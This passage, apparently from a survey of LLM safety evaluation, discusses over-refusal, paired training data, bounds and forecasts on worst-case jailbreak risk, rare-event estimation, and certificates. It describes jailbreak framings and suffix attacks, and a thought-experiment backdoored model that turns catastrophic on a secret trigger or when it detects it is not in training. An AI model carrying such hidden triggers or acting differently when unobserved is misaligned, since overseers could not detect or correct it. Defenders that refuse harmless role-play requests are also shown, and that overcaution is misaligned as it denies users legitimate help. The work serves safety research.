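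The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest, mainly those framed as fiction or role-play. Many jailbreak methods use these framings, so a defender that refuses requests because they are framed as fiction could do well against several unrelated attackers without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. To rule this out, developers should pair every set of unfamiliar attacks with harmless requests in the same style.

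### Paired harmless requests

The most direct remedy is to use the attacker's style in both harmful and harmless training prompts. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised forms. If half of the role-play prompts in a dataset are harmless, a defender that refuses all role-play will be wrong on half of them, so it has to learn another way to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the ablations of *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on harmful prompts without harmless ones led to exaggerated refusals, while the full mixture improved safety without causing such refusals.

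The harmless examples have to match the harmful ones in wording. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions with only 248 harmless requests built from the wording of the harmful training data. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama-3 model.

| Measure | Before safety training | Ordinary harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
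| Refuses database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful (OrBench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success on Sorry-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small matched set was far more useful than a much larger generic one, but the model still refused more than half of the OrBench requests and let a few more harmful requests through. The study identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so its figures may miss refusals worded differently and miscount some harmful answers.

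Developers can also look for the artifacts automatically. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu and colleagues mask one token of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. Another model then writes harmless requests that keep the most influential tokens, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. To reduce the defender's dependence on the chat template, Liu and colleagues also train it to respond safely when it cannot attend to the template's tokens. Together these changes cut over-refusal by more than 58%, and when an attacker removes the template, the resulting loss of safety is up to 72% smaller.

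*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs each plain harmful request with a disguised version and trains the model to refuse both in the same way. This directly teaches the model to ignore the disguise, but the model can't learn from these pairs that a disguised request may also be harmless. The test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of disguise.

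Paired data can introduce new artifacts. If one model writes all the attacks and another writes all the harmless counterparts, the defender can learn to tell the two models apart. Having the same attacker write both halves, with the same instructions and similar lengths, makes this harder. Developers can check for remaining artifacts by training a simple classifier on features such as length, punctuation and the first few words, since the defender can also use any feature that lets the classifier separate the two halves.

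How developers choose the safe answers also matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* takes them from the model's own responses and keeps a harmless prompt only if at least one of four responses was not a refusal. This takes little work, but it drops the 9% of these prompts that the model refused every time, which are the ones where it most needs to change. Another model or a person would have to write the answers to those prompts.

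Even perfectly matched pairs of attacks and harmless requests correct only the styles they contain. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, try to anticipate real attackers by repeatedly generating new requests that resemble jailbreaks, and they report lower attack success with no loss of usefulness. Each new style of attack then needs matching harmless requests. Hu and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by searching too weakly around each training prompt and errors caused by training on too small a part of natural language. Adding harmless requests addresses neither, so it can't make up for a family of attacks that the attack generator never produces.

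## How far the worst prompt found lies from the true worst prompt

Developers can't measure the harm from a kind of attack that the attacker never writes. A search can't find a prompt worse than the worst one that exists, so it gives only a lower bound on worst-case risk. If the highest L(x) it finds is 0.20, the true maximum could be anything from 0.20 to 1.

Even this lower bound can be too high if developers estimate L(x) from a few responses per prompt and then report the highest estimate. Suppose L(x) is 0.05 for each of 1,000 prompts, and the developers judge ten responses to each. By chance, about 12 prompts should get at least three harmful responses, so the worst will appear to have an L(x) of 0.3 or more. Estimating L(x) again from fresh responses to the selected prompt corrects this error.

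The gap between the measured maximum and the true one has four parts. Let H(x) be the true probability of a harmful response, which can differ from the judge's L(x). Let R be the prompts that real attackers could send and X the constraint set. Let G be the prompts that the trained attacker has a realistic chance of writing, say once in a billion attempts, and let S be the prompts it actually tried. If each of these sets contains the next, the gap is

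max_R H − max_S L = [max_R H − max_X H] + [max_X H − max_G H] + [max_G H − max_S H] + [max_S H − max_S L].

The brackets measure, in order, the harm from prompts outside the constraint set, from allowed prompts that the attacker can't produce, from producible prompts that the search missed, and from judge error. The first three can't be negative, but judge error can make the measured maximum too high or too low.

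Suppose the rules in the five-family example also exclude a sixth family with H(x) = 0.99. The attacker no longer writes E, it hasn't yet tried D, and the judge misses a quarter of harmful responses.

| Prompts considered | Highest probability of harm | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All that real attackers could send | 0.99 (sixth family) | – |
| Allowed by the developers | 0.95 (E) | 0.04 |
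| Producible by the attacker | 0.50 (D) | 0.45 |
| Tried in the search | 0.20 (C) | 0.30 |
| Tried in the search, as scored by the judge | 0.15 (C) | 0.05 |

The total gap is 0.84. Running the same attacker for longer can uncover D, but it can't find E or the sixth family.

### What random samples can rule out

The simplest test draws independent prompts from the reference distribution P. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from family E, the same as the training set of 1,000 described earlier, and a test of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. A million prompts from P would contain about 1,000 from E, so a developer could see no E prompts in testing and receive hundreds after release.

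If n independent samples from a distribution contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 3/n of that distribution. Lowering that limit from one in a thousand to one in a million takes 3 million samples instead of 3,000. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of measurement very expensive for robust classifiers. On their test set of about 100,000 examples, the best classifier missed only one fewer injury than the worst.

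A limit on how common failures are only weakly limits the harm from the worst prompt. Mean harm m is the sum of P(x) · L(x) over all prompts, where P(x) is the probability of prompt x and L(x) is the harm it causes, so no single L(x) can exceed m/P(x). Similarly, the average L(x) in a family of prompts E cannot exceed m/P(E). If m is below 1 in 100,000 and E has probability 1 in 1,000, that average is below 0.01. But if P picks uniformly among the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, the developers would need to show that m is below 10^(−90) to rule out a suffix that always works.

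### Samples from a trained attacker

These figures don't carry over to a trained attacker, which draws its prompts from its own distribution Q instead of P. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the developers can bound this attacker's success rate, but not how common dangerous prompts are under P. An attacker that has converged on D might write an E prompt only once in a million attempts, so 3,000 attacks would have a 99.7% chance of missing E entirely. A different attacker might write E prompts half the time, although they make up only 0.1% of P.

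If the developers know both distributions, they can correct for the difference by importance sampling, which gives each sample the weight P(x)/Q(x). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this method to estimate the probability of rare outputs. For prompt-level harm, it gives

E_P[L(x)] = E_Q[ (P(x)/Q(x)) · L(x) ].

For the attacker that writes E half the time, each E prompt gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. E's contribution to the average is then 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.00095, the same as under P.

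The correction fails if Q gives no probability to some harmful prompts, and this failure can't be detected from the samples. The correction can also be unreliable when Q gives every harmful prompt some probability. The optimal attacker with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 writes prompts from E 99.4% of the time. A set of 1,000 of its attacks has about a 96% chance of containing nothing from A, B or C, although those families account for 60% of mean harm under P. This attacker is therefore poorly suited to estimating the mean, even though it is the best at finding the worst family.

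Many trained attackers also violate the independence assumption. With a novelty bonus, the reward for each attack depends on earlier ones. GPT-Red revises its drafts after seeing the defender's responses, so computing Q(x) for a final attack would require summing the probabilities of every sequence of drafts that could lead to it.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts so far

Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst prompt in a large sample from a much smaller one. They rely on a result from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. Their method has four steps:

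1. Sample m prompts and estimate L(x) for each.
2. Convert each estimate to a score, ψ = −log(−log L(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have L(x) of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have L(x) of at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −log L(x) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If this trend continues, −log L(x) for the worst prompt falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast L(x) is then 0.0056 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for the worst of 100,000.

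To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would produce a particular harmful answer to each question. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

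In a smaller test that came closer to measuring real attacks, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come independently from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, a case they did not test. The method also assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the sample. In the five-family example, a sample of 1,000 prompts with none from E would contain about 49 from D, so the ten highest values would all be 0.50, with no sign of a jump to 0.95.

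The forecasts can still help with the part of the gap that comes from stopping a search too soon. If a trained attacker's parameters are fixed, developers can sample a few thousand attacks and forecast the worst of a million. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between many prompts from an attacker that needs little compute and fewer prompts from one that needs more. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was correct more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

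A deployment can be unsafe even if the forecast for its worst prompt is low. If a million prompts each have an L(x) of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is above 99.99%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk separately.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, study a narrower problem in which they can check the answers. They ask how often a model will choose a particular next token when its inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They ran small transformers with one, two or four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs each to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

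One approach searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the result by importance sampling. Another, activation extrapolation, works without finding such an input. Its best version records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and searching worked best.

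*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later reported problems with both approaches. The search methods often find no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

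Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a 10% chance give a combined probability of 1 in a billion. At each step, their algorithm discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution represents the model's real activations. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it usually overestimated. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that method for the same reason.

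These methods could also change how developers train defenders. Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With a search-based estimate, this is essentially adversarial training, and it misses any failures the search doesn't find. Training against an estimate based on activations could, in principle, lower the probability of failures that nobody has triggered. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to train a model until a reliable estimate of how often it would cause a catastrophe is acceptably small. So far, Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, have tested their methods only on single output tokens from small models, not on long conversations or plans.

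### The effort needed to find a failure

Developers can also measure how long a search takes to succeed. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to fool the classifier. A person using the software aid for eight hours would still find about 18 failures, down from 37 before the training.

Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Ziegler and colleagues infer that most of the remaining failures were there from the start, so three rounds of attacks had missed them. The measured effort to find a failure also depends on who is searching. The researchers found clearer descriptions of injury that fooled the classifier than the contractors did, partly because they used different strategies. Redwood Research later wrote, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that its original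 aim was a system that, as far as Redwood could tell, never produced an injurious continuation.

The effort of automated attackers can be measured in computation instead of working time. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on many harmful requests. The search was extensive, but the figure doesn't show how much of the space of possible attacks it covered.

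If a search of this size found nothing, and the chance of success per hour were constant, the developers could be 95% confident only that the same search would need, on average, more than about 230,000 further hours to find a working attack. A different attacker might need only a few minutes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a particular defense have broken defenses that passed fixed tests.

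Longer searches also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 safe responses harmful, 1,000 attempts against a perfectly safe defender will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. OpenAI expects its results to vary more when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the judge then have to withstand every attack. A longer search also can't reveal a kind of harmful response that the judge always overlooks.

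### An argument that a bad prompt always exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making bad behavior rare does not protect a model from attack. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, a well-behaved one with distribution P₊ and a badly behaved one with distribution P₋. Before it reads a prompt, the model gives P₋ a small weight α. Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 to 1, with lower scores for worse behavior. Their main theorem rests on three premises:

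1. The weight α is above zero.
2. P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.
3. The two writers remain distinguishable. For text written by P₋, each new sentence raises the logarithm of P₋'s probability relative to P₊'s by more than β on average, however long the text already is. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight.

The argument uses Bayes' rule. After the model reads a text s, the odds that it continues as the bad writer are

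[α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

If P₋ wrote s, the second factor grows exponentially with the number of sentences, on average, and eventually outweighs any α above zero. The theorem states that some prompt of

[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about five sentences. If safety training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. Choosing the best of n responses adds (log n)/β sentences, or about 0.9 for n = 100.

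Wolf and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama-2-13B-chat. They couldn't isolate the model's bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training could make bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger.

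The first premise is hard to avoid, because language models normally give every possible text some probability. The third is easier to challenge. Chat models distinguish the user's text from their own, and safety training includes many harmful user messages followed by refusals. After training on these examples, the well-behaved writer also gives harmful user messages a substantial probability, so such messages are weaker evidence for the bad writer. If each new sentence adds less and less evidence, the total may never outweigh a small α. Training on varied attacks could have this effect, although experiments by Wolf and colleagues show that it doesn't happen automatically.

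The second premise can fail too, because a model that starts to behave badly may still refuse once a request becomes dangerous enough. The theorem also covers only the model's own text, so a separate filter that blocked every harmful response would still keep the system safe. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the two-writer mixture is only one way to represent a language model, and that limiting prompt length could offer some protection. Their result gives a reason to expect dangerous prompts to remain after training, but it doesn't prove that every real system has one.

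### A trigger that no attacker can compute

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Paul Christiano's proposal for using adversarial training. Christiano also devised a thought experiment in which the method fails. In it, a model has stored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model behaves well unless its prompt contains those primes, in which case it does something catastrophic.

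The model can check proposed primes with one multiplication, but nobody is known to have found the right ones, and a random guess would be right less than once in 10^300 attempts. The dangerous prompt is short and the rules may allow it, so this failure belongs to the second part of the gap. Every attack during training fails, so the defender gets no signal to change. But L(x) is still 1 for a prompt that somebody might be able to write years later, with better computers or a new algorithm.

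The example is deliberately artificial and isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. Wu and Hilton discuss a less artificial version, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. An attacker would then have to imitate real use convincingly enough to trigger the bad behavior. A trigger could also depend on news published after training ends.

Altering a model's activations might expose failures that searching for prompts can't. In the RSA example, developers could put the model in the state it enters after recognizing the primes, then train away the catastrophic response without knowing the primes. Latent adversarial training searches for such states, but it could also miss the right one.

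In a related example from Wu and Hilton, a model computes SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding a text that produces a chosen string is practically impossible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate, because treating the output as random gives about 1 in 2^256. Similarly, a method based on understanding the model's calculations could reveal the RSA trigger without the primes.

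### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that harm can't exceed some limit for any prompt in a specified set. A search raises the lower bound on worst-case risk, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the worst prompt found in the set has an L(x) of 0.20 and the certificate gives a limit of 0.30, the true maximum over that set is between those two values.

Most certification methods calculate the limit over a relaxation, a larger set that contains all the allowed inputs but also impossible ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest one such technique for future work. Researchers have used similar methods to certify image classifiers against small pixel changes. For large language models, the impossible inputs can easily make the calculated limit too high to be useful.

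A defense called erase-and-check works without analyzing the model's internals. Suppose a filter correctly flags a harmful request, and an attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The system runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so the system flags the prompt whatever the attacker added.

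This guarantee covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens, including those no attacker could find. Within that set, it removes the second and third parts of the gap. It doesn't cover a reworded request, an attack placed at the beginning, a longer suffix, or a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form. No one has a complete formal definition of a harmful response, so a certificate usually has to rely on a filter or judge, which may be wrong.

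The extra checks also cause more refusals. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of texts and its errors are independent, checking 21 versions will wrongly flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure will be lower because errors on nearly identical texts usually coincide. Still, allowing for longer suffixes means checking more versions, which gives the filter more chances to refuse a harmless prompt.
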